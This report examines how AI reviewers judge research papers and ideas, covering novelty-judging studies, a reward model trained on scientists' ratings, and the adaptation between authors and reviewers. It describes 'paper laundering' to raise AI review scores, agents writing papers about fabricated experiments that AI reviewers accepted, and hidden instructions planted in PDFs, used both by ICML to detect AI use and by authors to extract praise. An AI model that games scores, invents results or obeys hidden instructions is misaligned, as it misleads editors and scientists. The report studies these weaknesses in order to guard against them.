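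A larger comparison used 8,015 ICLR papers, each with at least one human review and at least one review that a detector had classified as AI-generated. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of more scores is more reliable.

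Language models also tend to overrate the novelty of AI ideas. The two experts who compared research questions for Sinhahajari and colleagues mostly found the published questions less obvious than GPT-5.5's. But Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 41 of the same 50 pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 26. The comparison somewhat favoured the AI, because the model judges scored five AI questions per paper and counted the best. The format also made a large difference. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question above the published one for 27% of papers when they scored the questions separately, and for 49% when they saw them side by side.

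Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two ideas was more novel. One came from a highly rated ICLR paper that reviewers had praised for its originality, and the other from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been told only to produce a novel idea. The researchers assumed that the human idea was always more novel. A computer science professor who judged 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every time, although the study's strongest AI judge had chosen Claude's idea in 25 of them.

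In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When they removed that information and asked only which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. It changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, so it must often have been wrong under one of the two wordings, whichever ideas were really more novel.

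Searching for related papers helped some judges by up to 16 points and others not at all. Sometimes the search made a judge more dismissive. After seeing two papers that each contained half of an idea, the judge treated the idea as an obvious combination. More reasoning made little difference. Two systems built specifically to judge novelty, including the one in The AI Scientist-v2, did worse than a simple prompt that cost up to 32 times less.

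### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues ran a much larger test by giving three language models the same rating instructions as the 6,749 scientists they surveyed. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The models scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly helped.

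The researchers then paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The best existing tools were close to chance at predicting which one the scientist had preferred, so Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' choices.

The trained model is a reward model, which means that it gives each text a single number representing how much people would like it. If it gives hypotheses A and B the scores *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ, then

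probability that the scientist prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to assign high probabilities to the choices scientists made. The researchers also trained it to score two hypotheses further apart when the scientist's ratings differed more.

| Pairs predicted correctly | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
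|---|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Bao and colleagues compare these results with the 61.0% agreement between individual conference reviewers. But those reviewers were different people judging full papers, while the reward model predicts one scientist's preferences among five short hypotheses. The model's higher figures therefore don't show that it judges research better than a reviewer does.

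Training brought the model's judgments much closer to the scientists' opinions. It may also have taught the model their biases, since the same scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the model learned which ones the scientists thought were likely to be true, and the scientists may have been wrong.

### Why useful criticism isn't enough

The results for 2026 seem to conflict because the studies tested different skills. A useful criticism identifies a real fault that the authors can fix. Almost every paper has several such faults, so a reviewer could find five in either an excellent paper or a hopeless one. To tell the two papers apart, the reviewer has to decide how much each fault matters and whether the main result is valuable despite them. AI reviewers seem weakest at this weighing. The AAAI respondents thought AI reviewers dwelt on minor issues,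 and Kim and colleagues' scientists often called them too harsh.

An AI reviewer can give a convincing explanation and still give an unsound score. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a test from 1,381 ideas in ICLR submissions whose reviewers had closely agreed about novelty. The AI models gave reasons much like the reviewers', but their novelty scores differed substantially from the reviewers'.

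Matching human scores is a different skill from judging research quality. If reviewers favour polished writing or fashionable topics, a model can predict their scores by recognising those features. Reviewers are also inconsistent, so a model that matched one committee perfectly would still disagree with the next one.

Recognising good research means judging whether the findings are true and will prove useful, and those judgments should be checked against what happens later. Human experts are often poor at this too, as Wen and colleagues' prediction test suggests. A model could in principle learn to judge research better than people, but only if its developers train and test it on what happened to the research instead of reviewers' opinions.

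### Writing papers for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer that works well on ordinary papers may stop working once authors start writing to raise its scores. Baumann and colleagues tested this with what they call "paper laundering": they gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and told the model to rewrite the paper without improving the science. A single rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points and made the papers more similar to one another.

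Authors can do this without hiding instructions in the file or breaking any conference's rules, and they can repeat it until the score stops rising. An automated research system can do the same with every draft. A high score is useful evidence as long as it mostly reflects good experiments. If a system can also raise it by rewording claims or adding the kind of caveats the reviewer scores highly, an editor learns less about the experiments from the score. Miyai and colleagues saw something similar when some of their system's higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers.

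In the most extreme case, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers that agents wrote about fabricated experiments. Some of the reviewers pointed out signs of dishonesty and still gave a score high enough for acceptance. These results come from *BadScientist*, the prize-winning study from Agents4Science, and are cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites an audit of two automated research systems in which hidden faults were detected with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of the work.

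Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explore what could happen if authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted instead of exploring uncertain questions, and *y* the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. Then

author's gain from writing for acceptance = *α* + *βy*

reviewer's gain from a superficial review = *γ* + *κx*

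If *β* and *κ* are positive, each habit makes the other more rewarding. Superficial reviews favour papers written to please, and having many such papers to review gives reviewers a reason to hurry. With invented values of −1 for *α* and *γ* and 2 for *β* and *κ*, both gains are negative when *x* and *y* are 40%, so both habits die out. At 60% both gains are positive, so the habits spread until everyone has them. The same rules can therefore sustain careful or superficial reviewing, depending on where a field starts. The model describes a possible mechanism and isn't based on measurements of a real conference. Liu and colleagues suggest rewarding careful reviews and auditing papers thoroughly to keep these habits from taking over a field.

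### AI use in human reviews

Comparisons between AI and human reviewers depend on people having written the human reviews, which is no longer safe to assume. Reviewers used AI in 74.5% of the FARS reviews, about 210 of the 282. That figure doesn't distinguish between a volunteer who corrected their English with a chatbot and one who let it choose the score.

Baumann and colleagues report that detection software classified 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21%) at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models for writing, so many of these reviews may have followed the rules. The software can't distinguish a reviewer who studied the paper and asked a model to write up their opinion from one who never opened the paper.

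Conferences differ in how much they let reviewers use AI. NeurIPS barred reviewers from using language models for the main parts of reviewing in 2025. ICML had two policies in 2026, one that allowed reviewers to use AI to understand papers and polish their text, and one that banned it entirely. ICML enforced the ban by hiding instructions in the PDFs that reviewers downloaded. People would not notice the instructions, but a language model that read the file would follow them and leave a recognisable trace in its review. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers to get praise from AI reviewers.

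ICML's check flagged about 1% of all reviews, each written by someone who had agreed not to use AI. As a result, the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The true number of violations is probably higher, because a reviewer could avoid detection by pasting in only the visible text or rewording the model's answer.

In 2025, ICLR officially tested an AI system that gave reviewers feedback on their draft reviews, and 27% of those who received feedback changed their reviews. In a separate survey, 56% of that year's ICLR reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

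"Human expert review" may therefore mean only that a qualified person submitted the review, not that they formed the judgment in it. Two experts who consult the same model are no longer fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence, and adding more reviewers improves reliability by less. Developers who test an AI reviewer against recent conference scores may partly be measuring its agreement with other AI reviewers. In the FARS study, the automated reviewer's scores suggest that AI help might have made the volunteers more generous. If it did, experts working alone would have rated the papers lower than 3.23.

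Researchers who need a human verdict could ask experts to record their scores and reasons before they open an AI tool, and to report any changes they make afterwards. This would keep benefits that a ban on AI would remove, such as getting the code checked.
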